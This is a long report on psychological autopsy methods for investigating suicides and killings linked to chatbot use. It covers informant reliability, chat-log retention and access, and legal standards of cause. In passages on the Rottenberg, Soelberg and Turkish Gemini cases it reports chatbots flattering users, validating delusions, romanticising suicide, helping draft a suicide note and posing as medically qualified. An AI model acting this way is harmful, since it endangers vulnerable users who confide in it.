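Researchers who defend the method have tested it in two ways. One is to compare the diagnosis from a psychological autopsy with the one a clinician made while the person was alive. In a 1996 study of 131 people, Thomas Kelly and John Mann found good agreement between the two, though it was weaker for personality disorders. *A psychological autopsy study of suicide among Inuit in Nunavut* cites their study as support for the method. But this test only works for people who had seen a clinician, and some relatives may have been repeating a diagnosis the doctor had given them.

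Another way to test informants is to interview people who survived a suicide attempt and, separately, someone who knows them. *The validity of proxy-based data in suicide research* (Conner, 2001) compared the diagnoses from these two sources for 80 such patients aged 50 or over. Agreement was substantial for major depression, bipolar disorder and dependence on alcohol or drugs, and moderate for anxiety disorders and most psychoses. It was poor for substance abuse that fell short of dependence. However, both sets of diagnoses also drew on the patients' earlier medical records, which would have made them more alike.

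Chan, Pang and Chiu (2007), in *Validity of Best-estimate Methodology in Assessing Psychosocial Risk Factors*, studied 71 people treated at a Hong Kong hospital after a suicide attempt. One psychiatrist interviewed the patient and read the medical file, while another interviewed the informant without seeing the file. Their agreement on the main current diagnosis was still substantial. However, these informants were unusually good, since 73 percent lived with the patient and 85 percent said they had seen the patient the day before the attempt.

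The Hong Kong informants were reliable about events that other people could see, such as a separation, a death in the family, unemployment or a suicide note. They were much less reliable about planning, precautions against rescue, and quarrels with family or friends. Chan and colleagues suggest that some informants had taken part in the quarrels and were embarrassed, while others didn't know about them. *The Validity of Proxy-Based Data in Suicide Research* (Conner, Conwell and Duberstein, 2003), a companion to the study of older patients, likewise supported using informants for suicidal behaviour and for some, but not all, life events and aspects of social support.

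Informants are worse at reporting suicidal thoughts. *Concordance of Self- and Proxy-reported Suicide Ideation in Depressed Adults* (Heisel, Conwell and colleagues, 2011) compared reports from 109 psychiatric patients with reports from a relative, friend or other supporter of each. On the broadest measure, 87 patients reported suicidal thoughts, and their supporters missed this in 16 cases. Agreement (kappa) was 0.36 on that measure and 0.12 for active suicidal thoughts in the past week.

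The supporters seem to have been responding to how depressed the patient looked. They gave patients an average depression score of 27.4 when they correctly recognised suicidal thoughts and 11.4 when they missed them, although the second figure comes from only nine pairs. Families are therefore most likely to report that nothing was wrong when a suicidal person was still getting up, joking and applying for jobs.

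### Two informants

Zhang, Wang and Fang (2018), in *How to integrate proxy data from two informants in life event assessment*, tested whether a second informant helps. They asked 416 living people in rural China about 64 kinds of life event, then asked two informants the same questions about each person. The first informant was usually a close relative and the second a friend, colleague or neighbour. In the table, a "false report" means that at least one informant reported an event in that category but the person did not.

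| Type of event | Found by the first informant | Found by at least one of the two | False reports with two informants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | 55% | 62% | 11% |
| Family life | 63% | 73% | 20% |
| Work and study | 26% | 45% | 14% |
| Health | 49% | 62% | 17% |
| Legal and other | 14% | 22% | 9% |

Even with two informants, more than half of the people who had an event at work or in their studies would have seemed to have had none. Zhang and colleagues recommend counting an event if either informant reports it, except in family life, where the close relative alone gave a more accurate total. They conclude that informants often leave out events but seldom report ones that never happened.

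That rule works for estimating how common an event is in a group, but it is risky in a single case. Across the five categories, at least one informant reported an event 487 times, and the person confirmed 266 of these (55 percent). When both informants reported an event, the person confirmed it 127 times out of 137 (93 percent). An investigator should therefore trust a report much more when two people make it independently. If neither informant reports an event, that is weak evidence that it didn't happen.

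### What the tests mean for the 90 percent

These results don't support the strongest version of Hjelmeland's criticism, at least for depression. Informants who know someone well can often tell that the person was ill, even if they cannot answer every question about symptoms. The comparison groups can also be used to estimate how large the error in the 90 percent figure might be. In the INSERM report, 27 percent of the comparison subjects were diagnosed with a mental disorder. If all of those diagnoses were mistakes, researchers may have wrongly diagnosed the same share of healthy people among the suicides. In that case, and if they missed nobody who was ill, a true rate of about 86 percent would produce the reported 90.

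This calculation is weakest in assuming that informants make the same mistakes about both groups. They may not, because a relative of a living person has no death to explain. Chan and colleagues found signs of this problem even among relatives of people who had survived. About a fifth of the patients who did not meet the criteria for current depression by their own account did meet them by the informant's. The researchers suggest that informants were "searching for meaning", and that an illness may have been a less shameful explanation than a family conflict. They also acknowledge that some patients may have played down their depression.

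Informants presumably feel a stronger need for an explanation after a death, and studies of survivors cannot measure how much stronger. The tests therefore give reasonable grounds for trusting a sister who says her brother had been depressed for years, but much less support for her opinion about why he died.

Informants find personality harder to judge than illness. *Concordance of DSM-IV Axis I and II diagnoses* (2004) compared interviews with people themselves to interviews with informants, and found correlations from 0.22 to 0.72 for individual personality disorders. An expert who tells a court that someone was "dependent by nature" and would have become attached to any chatbot is using one of the least reliable parts of a psychological autopsy.

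### What informants never knew

Sophie Rottenberg's parents were about as well placed as informants can be. She moved in with them in Ithaca, New York, in the autumn of 2024, when her mental health was getting worse. Her father, Jonathan Rottenberg, is a psychologist who studies depression and has had it himself. According to NPR, her parents knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, but her job search seemed to explain it. By Thanksgiving she was using the word "depression". They helped her find a therapist and see doctors, but nobody around her knew that she was suicidal. She died in early February 2025.

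That spring, her parents could have accurately described her insomnia, anxiety and job search to an investigator, but not her conversations with ChatGPT. WKBW reports that her mother, Laura Reiley, had already searched her text messages, search history and journals. The family found the nearly 1,800-page ChatGPT log in July, five months after her death.

According to WKBW, she had also instructed ChatGPT, which she had adapted to act as a therapist called Harry, to keep the conversations private and not to refer her to professionals. The chatbot still recommended professional help and the 988 crisis line. It is not clear whether she called.

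Reiley had seen some of the chatbot use without recognising it. She remembers going in to her daughter in the mornings and finding that she had "clearly been on her phone for a while". If an interviewer had asked in March whether Sophie relied on a chatbot, Reiley would probably have said no. If asked what the mornings were like, she might have mentioned the phone, which might have led someone to the log four months earlier. Investigators should ask informants what they saw before asking what they think it meant.

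Concealment seems to be common before suicide. *The Mask of Suicide* (2022) reports interviews with 95 bereaved people, 80 percent of whom described something suggesting that the dead person had been hiding their state of mind. This figure is hard to interpret, because someone who missed the signs has a reason to believe there were none to see. But Heisel and colleagues cite a study that does not depend on relatives, in which 78 percent of psychiatric patients had denied suicidal thoughts to someone within minutes or hours of their deaths.

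Parents of teenagers face the same difficulty, and agreement between parent and child is poor in both directions. Psychiatric News (2019) describes a study in which 48.4 percent of adolescents denied the suicidal thoughts that their parents reported. Probably some of these parents were mistaken and some of the adolescents were hiding the truth. After a death, nobody can ask the teenager. A parent who says "he was suicidal for a year" may be right, but an investigator should look for support from a friend, a doctor or a dated message.

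Friends can supply some of the missing information. In the Dutch study of youth suicides, Looijmans and colleagues found that peers also knew more about the emotional impact of events that seemed to have set off the crisis. But interviewing more people doesn't help when the person, like Rottenberg, has told nobody.

### What grief and time do to an account

Bias also affects what informants do know. Someone in deep grief may remember the last months as uniformly dark, or be unable to criticize the person who died. Guilt can lead one father to leave out a warning he ignored, and another to decide that an ordinary bad mood was a warning he missed.

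Bereaved people also look for a reason. Kaya and colleagues note that informants may unintentionally reinterpret someone's behaviour to fit what happened later. *Impulsivity and aggression in suicide across age and sex* acknowledges that relatives of people who died by suicide may have emphasised impulsive or aggressive behaviour in retrospect. A chatbot offers an unusually complete reason because it is new, it was there every night and nobody in the family has to take the blame. It may be the right reason, but a family might settle on it even if it were wrong, so their certainty is weak evidence.

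A longer delay before the interview gives these influences more time to affect what informants say. *Risk factors for suicide in Hungary* interviewed informants a median of five days after the death, while Freuchen and colleagues waited at least two years. Five days leaves little time for a settled family story to form, but the relatives may be in shock and in no state to consent. Dates can also shift quite quickly. In RNZ's account of the Rottenberg case, the conversations came to light six months after the death, not five. The difference doesn't affect her story, but in another case a one-month error could reverse the order of a job loss or break-up and the start of heavy chatbot use.

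### Publicity, other families, the log and the lawsuit

News coverage has given families a ready-made account of how a chatbot death happens, in which a lonely person confides in a program that flatters them and then withdraws from everyone else. A mother who has read several such stories may remember her son's withdrawal more clearly than the three years of depression that came before it.

Contact with other bereaved families can be a great comfort, but it can also make accounts more alike. If six families in a support group all say that the chatbot "isolated" their child, an investigator can't treat these as six independent observations, because the word may have come from one family. Interviewers should ask each family what their child stopped doing, when, and who noticed. They should also ask whether and when the informant joined a group, without holding membership against them.

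Reading the log affects an informant's account the most, because it changes what the informant knows about the person. Reiley told NPR that her first reaction was "blind rage" at how the chatbot had answered medical questions as if it were qualified. NPR also reports that she now sees how ashamed her daughter had been of falling apart. She may have sensed that shame at the time or learned of it from the log. If she learned of it from the log, her account and the log are a single piece of evidence for it, and an investigator who counted them as two would be too confident.

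Relatives who have read the log remain valuable informants. Reiley said that the suicide note ChatGPT helped to write did not sound like her daughter. Making that judgement required both knowing her daughter and reading the note.

A lawsuit adds a financial stake. It also leads plaintiffs to repeat their account to lawyers, reporters and perhaps an expert, which may make it smoother and more certain without making it more accurate. The family may also have been advised not to discuss earlier suicide attempts or drinking. Informants who don't sue are not necessarily neutral either. Reiley and her husband chose not to sue, and she campaigns for regulation of chatbots. Her account may be entirely accurate, but a new detail could be awkward for her public position.

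The company's witnesses have a stake as well. With every witness, an investigator should give most weight to what the person said before they had a reason to care how it sounded, such as a text to a friend, a remark to a doctor or a statement to the police on the day of the death.

### When the person survives

People who survive a suicide attempt can answer questions that nobody can answer after a death. *From Digital Companion to Suicide Facilitator* (Ozcosar, Köse and Kulacaoğlu Öztürk, 2026) describes a 27-year-old man in Turkey with recurrent major depression and no earlier attempts. He began or held a ten-day conversation with Google's Gemini about two weeks before he came to hospital after an attempt. The chatbot at first directed him to emergency hotlines. Later, according to the psychiatrists, it romanticised suicide and ended by wishing him peace and saying goodbye.

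The psychiatrists examined him, measured his depression repeatedly and read the chat records with his consent, so his case is much better documented than most cases reported in the press. This evidence confirms that he was ill, that he made an attempt and that the chatbot wrote those words, but not that the words moved him to act. Ozcosar and colleagues say only that the conversation "coincided" with his worsening state.

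A survivor can help with that question, though. An interviewer could ask him whether he had decided before the tone of the replies changed, why he did not call the hotlines, and whether he took the goodbye seriously or thought it absurd. He too may be ashamed or looking for a reason, so his answers would be imperfect, but the investigator could check each one against the timestamps.

Interviewing a relative as well would provide a third account of the same ten days. Suppose his sister said that he had seemed better that week, the log showed him awake until five every morning, and he explained that he had been pretending. Researchers would then know what she had missed. After a few dozen such cases, they could say which kinds of answer about chatbot use are usually right. The results might not apply to deaths, because people who survive may differ from those who die, and their relatives are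 frightened but not bereaved.

### Reducing the bias, and testing whether it works

The most useful step is to interview informants before they see the chat log. If investigators obtain the log first, they can tell the family that it exists, explain why they would like to interview them before they read it, and offer a date within days. They should not conceal the log or make access to it conditional on the interview. When the family found the log, as in Rottenberg's case, it is too late to do this with the parents, but a colleague or former flatmate may not have read it. The investigator should date and lock the first statement, then record later changes separately.

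Investigators should also ask every informant which parts of the log they have read, what coverage they have seen, and whether they have talked to other families or to a lawyer, since any of these might have shaped their account. Investigators cannot remove these influences, but they can check whether the informants who have had the least contact with the log and the lawsuit tell a similar story to the others. Having several informants helps most when they learned what they know separately, so two parents who have discussed the death every evening for a year are closer to one informant than two.

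Blind rating can help with the next stage. One person removes every mention of the chatbot from the interview transcripts, and two assessors who know nothing about the case rate the earlier depression, the sleep loss and the withdrawal. A third person then compares the dates they give with the chat log. This prevents an assessor who already blames the chatbot from dating the decline to the day the account was opened. Neither blind rating nor a consensus meeting between assessors can correct errors in the informant's memory.

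Researchers could measure how well the first of these remedies works by recruiting people who had survived a suicide attempt after using a chatbot and who agreed to share their logs, along with one informant for each survivor. Each informant would read a summary of the log that the survivor had approved. Half of the informants, chosen at random, would be interviewed before reading it and the other half afterwards. Raters who did not know an informant's group would compare the answers with the log's timestamps and the survivor's own account. If reading the summary raised the share of informants who named the chatbot as the main reason from 50 to 70 percent, a study with about 93 informants in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase.

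Recruitment would be slow. Chan and colleagues enrolled 71 patients in a year at a hospital serving 400,000 people. If a quarter of such patients had used a chatbot and agreed to take part, the study would need about ten hospitals of that size for a year. Some survivors would not want a relative to see even a summary, and a clinician should be able to exclude anyone the disclosure might endanger.

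That study would leave out the effect of bereavement, which is the main point in dispute between Hjelmeland and the method's defenders. Researchers could use chat logs to measure part of that effect. After suicides and after other sudden deaths, such as heart attacks, they could ask relatives who had not seen the log how often the person used a chatbot, at what hours and since when, and compare the answers with the account records. If relatives overstated the use after suicides but not after the other deaths, the difference would estimate how much the need to explain a suicide changes what people remember.

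## Who can obtain the chat logs, and whether they are complete

Comparing relatives' memories with the account records requires obtaining the records and identifying what is missing from them. Sophie Rottenberg's family didn't have to request the log because it was on her laptop. Families who are locked out of an account have to go to the company or a court. Even families with the password see only part of what the company stores.

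### What ChatGPT keeps and what it deletes

According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company keeps ordinary ChatGPT conversations until the user deletes them. A deleted chat disappears from view at once, and support staff cannot restore it. OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it must keep the chat for security or legal reasons or has already separated it from the user's identity. An investigator could not connect chats separated in this way to the person who died.

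Some conversations never enter the history. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat FAQ*, nobody can reopen a *temporary chat* from the history unless the user saves it, though the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days. Using ChatGPT without signing in leaves nothing in the user's account. Uploaded files follow separate rules, so a photograph may survive after the user deletes the chat about it.

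Investigators conducting a psychological autopsy are advised to wait two to six months before contacting the family. If the person cleared their chat history on the night they died, OpenAI would have been due to erase it after 30 days, at least a month before the investigator made contact. Someone therefore has to ask the company within days of the death to preserve the account, before anyone knows whether the chats are relevant.

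Chats that users deleted in the summer of 2025 may still exist. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in May 2025 the court ordered the company to preserve logs it would otherwise have erased. OpenAI's duty to preserve further logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep those it had already set aside, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025). An investigator looking into a death from those months should ask whether the set-aside logs include the person's deleted chats. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the publishers have since asked for sanctions against OpenAI, accusing it of deleting conversation logs. The accusation is unproven, but it is a good reason to ask any company for a written account of what it has deleted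 and when.

### What an export leaves out

A ChatGPT user can request a copy of the whole account. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, the copy can take up to seven days to arrive, and the download link for an export requested in ChatGPT's settings expires after 24 hours. The file contains the conversations in a format that software can search, along with other account data. Exporting cannot restore deleted chats. Someone who cannot sign in can apply through a privacy portal, but may have to show that they control the email address or phone number on the account. A family with access to the dead person's email can probably get the log within about a week. If the person used a business account, the investigator has to ask the employer.

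An export is much better evidence than screenshots. ChatGPT lets users edit a message or ask for another reply, so one conversation can have several branches, and a screenshot shows only one. The other branches matter because someone who asked for a new reply five times before getting the one they wanted was behaving quite differently from someone who got it the first time.

An export of the chat logs probably won't show everything that shaped a reply. It may include the model's name, but OpenAI changed GPT-4o more than once while keeping the name. Only the company can reliably supply the exact version, the hidden instructions it gave the model, and what the memory feature added to a conversation on a given day. It also holds the records from its safety systems and from any staff review of the account.

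Those internal records also matter in a case about a living user. In April 2026 a woman suing as Jane Doe told a San Francisco court that ChatGPT had reinforced her former boyfriend's delusions and that she was in danger from him. She alleges that OpenAI's automated safety system deactivated his account in August 2025 and that an employee restored it the next day. OpenAI said it suspended the account on 8 April 2026, when it was first informed of the situation, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI's review records might show what it knew in August, which the man's conversations cannot establish. In the *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), her lawyers asked for his account activity records as well as his complete chat logs.

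Outside firms may hold some records of ChatGPT conversation reviews. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users have filed a proposed class action alleging that workers at other firms read millions of ChatGPT conversations without users' consent. If the allegation is true, an investigator should ask OpenAI which contractors saw the dead person's chats and what those contractors wrote about them.

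### The Soelberg and Adams logs

Before Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself at their home in Connecticut, he posted several hours of videos in which he scrolled through his ChatGPT conversations. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that the chatbot told him he was not mentally ill, agreed that people were conspiring against him and said he had been chosen for a divine purpose. The public chats include no specific conversation about killing himself or his mother.

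First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in a California state court in December 2025. The bank alleges that ChatGPT validated Soelberg's delusions, directed them at his mother and never suggested that he speak to a mental health professional. It also alleges that OpenAI refused to give it the full chat history. According to Dataconomy, the complaint says OpenAI invoked a separate confidentiality agreement. OpenAI said it would review the filings and was continuing to improve how ChatGPT responds to distress, but it did not address the merits of the allegations.

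The bank cannot establish from the videos alone that ChatGPT "never" suggested professional help. Soelberg chose what to post, presumably conversations that he thought proved him right, and he had little reason to publish any in which ChatGPT urged him to see a doctor. The unseen conversations could also be far worse for OpenAI than the public ones. The bank says it has not received the logs, but its lawyer, Jay Edelson, said that they "promise to document that pattern in detail", as quoted in Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*.

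Adams's executor, a bank, also has a weaker claim to the account than Soelberg's estate, because the bank alleges that she never used ChatGPT. Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, filed a separate federal suit on 29 December 2025. The state case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and the federal case concerns whether it contributed to Soelberg's suicide, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

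OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss or suspend Lyons's suit because it overlaps with the state case. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, as Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports. His ruling did not deal with the chat logs, and there appears to be no public ruling on who may read the rest of them. If the two estates receive different extracts, two courts could judge the same man's state of mind on different evidence.

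### When the account holder has died

OpenAI's *Deleting your ChatGPT account* gives relatives some guidance, mostly on how to stop a dead person's subscription. It also invites them to contact support if they want the account deleted, even if they can't access the person's email. It does not describe any way to request a copy of the chats. A parent closing a dead child's accounts could therefore ask OpenAI to erase the log without realising that it might be evidence.

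Google's Inactive Account Manager lets users choose in advance who receives their data if they stop using the account. It can cover Gmail, but according to veda.ng, a personal website, Google's help pages don't list the memory of its chatbot, Gemini, among the data users can share. According to the site, Facebook users can name a "legacy contact", who can look after the profile but cannot read private messages. The site also cites an Ars Technica report that Instagram, TikTok and X mostly deactivate or delete an account when someone reports the user's death.

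Chat logs can also pass to a new owner when a company fails. Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that play characters, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, 2026). In early December the company announced that a buyer had won the auction for its platform, subject to court approval (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). It said that user data would move to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

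Someone investigating an adult's death would then have to approach the new owner. A child's records would stay with the bankrupt company, which may soon have no staff to search them and little reason to pay for storing them. Keeping children's chats from a buyer is sensible, but the logs that bereaved parents are most likely to need could be lost unless the court also orders them preserved. Families who are already suing can ask the court to protect particular accounts, but nobody will do that for a child whose parents don't yet know the child used the service.

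### Legal routes in the United States

American investigators have three main ways to obtain a chat log from a company that won't hand it over voluntarily, and they can use all three to get adults' records.

In *discovery*, each side in a lawsuit can require the other to produce relevant documents. A family suing OpenAI can use discovery to seek the chat logs directly, but someone in a different dispute, such as one with a life insurer, needs a subpoena. OpenAI (2026) accepts civil subpoenas and court orders only if they come from one of two California courts or have been endorsed by a California court. It asks for the period in question and enough information to identify the account, such as an email address, and warns that a name or phone number alone may not be enough. For users in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, lawyers must serve OpenAI's Irish company instead.

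Courts can order the release of chat logs quickly when they see a reason to. Doe sued on 9 April 2026, and the following week a judge ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers copies of the man's chat logs by 17 April. But Doe said she was in immediate danger, and the executor of someone who has died can seldom argue that.

Judges have so far given little weight to the privacy of chats held by chatbot companies. In January 2026 Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order for OpenAI to produce 20 million logs in the copyright case. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three safeguards he relied on: the reduced number of logs, the removal of identifying details and an order restricting their use. He considered the privacy interests in chats that users "voluntarily disclosed to OpenAI" weaker than those in secretly recorded phone calls, according to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI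 must produce millions of user conversation logs in discovery*. The law firm O'Melveny describes a similar ruling, in which Judge Jed Rakoff found that a user of Anthropic's Claude had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality.

These rulings are of limited help to investigators. Removing identifying details works for a sample of 20 million chats, but not when investigators need to know what one person typed. A court may also protect some conversations for other reasons. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026) reports that a New York judge rejected a subpoena because the user's chats were legal research for a lawsuit. Someone who had used ChatGPT to prepare for a custody dispute might leave similar material in their log, possibly from an especially distressing time.

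The second route is a search warrant. Under its policy for government requests, OpenAI (2026) gives American agencies basic account details in response to a subpoena, but releases the content of chats only under a warrant or its equivalent. OpenAI received 75 requests for content in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in 62 of them, according to its *Government requests for user data*. In the first half of 2026 it received 146, according to its *Trust & transparency*. But to get a warrant, police normally need probable cause to believe that a crime has occurred, and after a suicide they may have no crime to investigate.

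Officials don't need a warrant to ask OpenAI to preserve the data. OpenAI will keep it for 90 days, and for another 90 if they ask again. The policy covers representatives of government agencies as well as police, so a coroner should be able to make the request. This is the easiest step in the process, and a coroner could take it whenever a family mentions heavy chatbot use. However, 180 days is not much longer than Rottenberg's family took to find her log.

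An executor can also ask for the log on the dead person's behalf, but the law is unsettled. The federal Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts certain providers from disclosing their customers' messages. It allows disclosure if the sender or recipient consents, but has no exception for ordinary civil subpoenas. In *Ajemian v. Yahoo!* (2017), the highest court in Massachusetts held that a dead man's representatives could consent to the release of his emails. But Congress wrote the Act with messages between people in mind. When someone types to ChatGPT, the recipient is arguably OpenAI, which could then consent to disclosure on its own.

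Most states have also adopted the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act. It generally lets an executor obtain a list of the dead person's electronic communications, but the executor needs the person's prior consent or a court order to read them. Access to other digital property, such as stored documents, is easier. An executor would therefore want a court to treat a chat log as a document, while a company that wanted to withhold it would call it a communication. Either argument is plausible, because a chat log records a conversation but only one participant was a person.

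The same law gives priority to any choice the user made through an online tool like Google's, even over a will. OpenAI could avoid much of this uncertainty by asking users who, if anyone, should receive their chats after they die.

### British powers after a child's death

After campaigning by bereaved parents, the United Kingdom created special powers for investigating children's deaths. One of those parents was the father of Molly Russell, who died in 2017 at the age of 14. Her inquest took almost five years, partly because of delays in getting data from social media companies. A coroner can now ask Ofcom, the communications regulator, for help. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can require a regulated service to provide information about what the child did and saw on it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 adds a way to make services preserve the child's data while the coroner investigates.

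| Power | Does it reach chatbots? | Does it reach adults' records? | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act 2023 | Only those that count as regulated services | No | Information for the coroner |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | The same | No | Preservation, without disclosure |

As Parliament passed it, the Online Safety Act covers search engines and services on which users share content with each other. Ofcom considers a chatbot covered if users can share its output or their own chatbots with each other, or if it searches several websites. The Act therefore probably covers Character.AI, and ChatGPT when it searches the web, but it may not cover a companion app that only offers private one-to-one chats with a bot. Ministers have since proposed widening the Act's coverage of chatbots.

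The age limit excludes more of the disputed cases, because Rottenberg, Bowen Wan and Soelberg were all adults. If they had lived in London, a coroner would have had to rely on a general power to demand documents, which is hard to enforce against a company in California. OpenAI's policy allows the company to answer some foreign officials directly if their demand is valid in their own country and consistent with US law. Otherwise, the company expects them to use formal channels between governments, which mostly serve criminal investigations.

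### Sealed transcripts

A chat log obtained for a lawsuit may remain closed to people outside the case. OpenAI filed Adam Raine's transcripts under seal, so only the judge and the parties could read them. It said it wanted to limit how much sensitive material became public. In an update on 17 December 2025, OpenAI reported that Raine's family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, and said it would follow the court's decision.

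The seal mainly affects outsiders, since experts for both sides can read the same text and challenge each other's selections. OpenAI bases its defence on a full reading of the chat history, which the public cannot check. The Washington Post could count ChatGPT's warnings only because the family's lawyers gave it the data. Outsiders can therefore check the logs only if one of the parties thinks that sharing them will help its case.

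A protective order can also keep documents confidential if nobody files them in court. If the case settles, the log may stay confidential permanently. Researchers comparing many deaths would then have lawyers' quotations from cases that damaged a company's image, but nothing from cases that settled quietly.

### The case against automatic disclosure

Some people would not have wanted their relatives to read their chats after they died. Rottenberg told ChatGPT to keep their conversations private. Another user might have written about being gay in a family that would not accept it, or about abuse by the parent who is now asking for the log. The chats can also contain living people's secrets, such as a friend's abortion or a brother's debts. If users expected their families to receive everything, some would stop confiding or switch to temporary chats, which would leave investigators with less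 evidence.

Data protection law gives dead people little protection. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not apply to them, though member states can make their own rules. Some privacy researchers want chatbot companies to verifiably delete a user's personal data after the user dies or stops using the account for a long time. That would protect someone with an abusive parent, but it could also have erased Rottenberg's log before her family found it.

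These are strong reasons not to send every log to the next of kin, but much weaker reasons to let only the company read the logs, since strangers at the company already have access to the dead person's secrets. They are especially weak when the company is defending itself against a claim about the death, because it then has an interest in the result.

*Staged access* is a reasonable compromise. The company first preserves everything, and nobody reads it. Investigators then receive the times and lengths of the messages, the models used and any safety flags. These are often enough to tell whether the person used the chatbot heavily and when their use increased. If the chats seem relevant from these records, a neutral reader reviews the content and passes on the parts relevant to the death. The parties' experts can ask for more, and a judge or coroner settles disagreements.

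The weak point is that the neutral reader may misjudge what is relevant. Someone looking for mentions of suicide might discard weeks of messages about a dying dog, when the dog was the person's main reason for getting up in the morning. The experts should therefore see a random sample of what the reader left out. For a log as long as Wan's, 1 percent would be about 2,700 messages, which two people could read in a few days.

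A neutral custodian should hold the master copy, because both sides have reasons to present it selectively. The court or coroner could appoint a forensic laboratory or a university data archive that already handles medical records. Before anyone outside the inquiry sees the text, the custodian can replace each name with a fixed label, so that "Friend A" is the same person throughout. Labels protect people as well as blacking out the names would, and they still let a reader see, for example, that the person who died had stopped mentioning their closest friend in March.

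Users could also be allowed to keep their chats from their family while accepting that an official inquiry might read them. This would respect a wish like Rottenberg's better than giving her parents everything or letting the company decide.

### A minimum evidence package

OpenAI may reject a vague or very broad request, so investigators should know what to ask for before they contact the company. The following records would let a second investigator check the first one's work.

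| Record | What it should contain | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat files | Every surviving message with its time and identifier, including edited messages and replaced replies | What each side wrote, and in what order |
| Account activity | Sign-ins, devices, periods of use, and when anyone deleted or exported chats | Whether conversations are missing and whether someone else used the account |
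| Product record | App, exact model version, hidden instructions, memory and settings for each date | Which product produced the replies |
| Safety record | Automatic flags, staff reviews, warnings and suspensions | What the company noticed and did |
| Custody record | Who has held each copy, when they received it, and its hash | Whether anyone has changed the files |
| Gap record | Dates of each gap, possible reasons, and what the investigator did to check | How far the log supports a conclusion |
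| Redaction record | The place of and reason for every removal | Whether a removal could change the meaning |

A *hash* is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. Changing a single comma in the file produces a different hash, so two experts whose files have the same hash can be confident that the files are identical. Whoever first receives the log should calculate its hash that day, before opening or converting the file, and send it to the other side. The hash cannot show that the log was complete or genuine when it arrived, because it doesn't reveal earlier changes, such as the deletion of a week of messages.

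Investigators need other checks to tell whether the logs are complete, and the best is to compare two copies. Suppose the family exported the account four days after the death, and the company produced its own copy a year later. Messages that appear only in the company's copy may be ones the person had deleted but the company had to keep. If some appear only in the family's copy, that suggests somebody deleted them after the death, and the activity record might show from which device.

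If there is only one copy, investigators can compare it with the activity record. For example, the company's records might show that the person used ChatGPT on 61 days, while the log has messages from only 54. On the other seven days, the person could have used temporary chats, deleted the conversations, or opened the app without typing anything. The company should provide a signed statement that says which of these its systems can distinguish and lists the systems it searched. Where the company's systems can't distinguish them, the person's phone may help by showing how long the app was open on each of those days.

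Investigators should account for gaps in the logs when drawing conclusions. Missing days from the previous autumn may make little difference. If the last four days of the person's life are missing, the investigator can describe how the conversations developed until then, but has no basis for saying whether the chatbot encouraged the person at the end or tried to stop them.

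## What standard of cause a finding should meet

A family and a chatbot company can agree that the chat log is complete and accurate and still disagree about whether the chatbot caused the death, because they may mean different things by "caused". A mother may mean that the chatbot made her son worse, which could be true even if the company's lawyers are right that he would have died anyway.

The lawsuits against OpenAI mix these meanings. In February 2026 a judge grouped 12 of them in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), without ruling on cause. The group has since grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The lawyers who asked for the grouping wrote that ChatGPT "can cause psychosis", but also that such chatbots risk worsening existing mental health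 problems or contributing to new ones. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

### Separating the questions

An investigator should make separate findings on what the chatbot said, whether its replies departed from a safety standard, and whether the departure changed the outcome.

Investigators can usually establish from the log what the chatbot said. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese father, is suing OpenAI over the suicide of his 15-year-old son Mathias. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026), he says that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT, and that the conversations convinced Mathias that someone of his character was bound to suffer. Anyone with the log can check that count, but it doesn't establish what Mathias would have done without those sessions.

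An investigator needs a written rule, such as the company's policy on that date, to judge whether a reply departed from a safety standard. The applicable legal standard is in dispute. According to The San Francisco Focal, OpenAI argues in court filings that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If judges treat it as a product, families can argue that the design was defective without proving that anyone at OpenAI was careless, but they would still have to prove cause.

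Whether a chatbot broke a safety rule does not settle whether it contributed to a death. A reply that broke a rule had no effect if the person closed the app before it appeared, and a chatbot that followed every rule can still contribute, perhaps by talking with someone until four every morning for a month.

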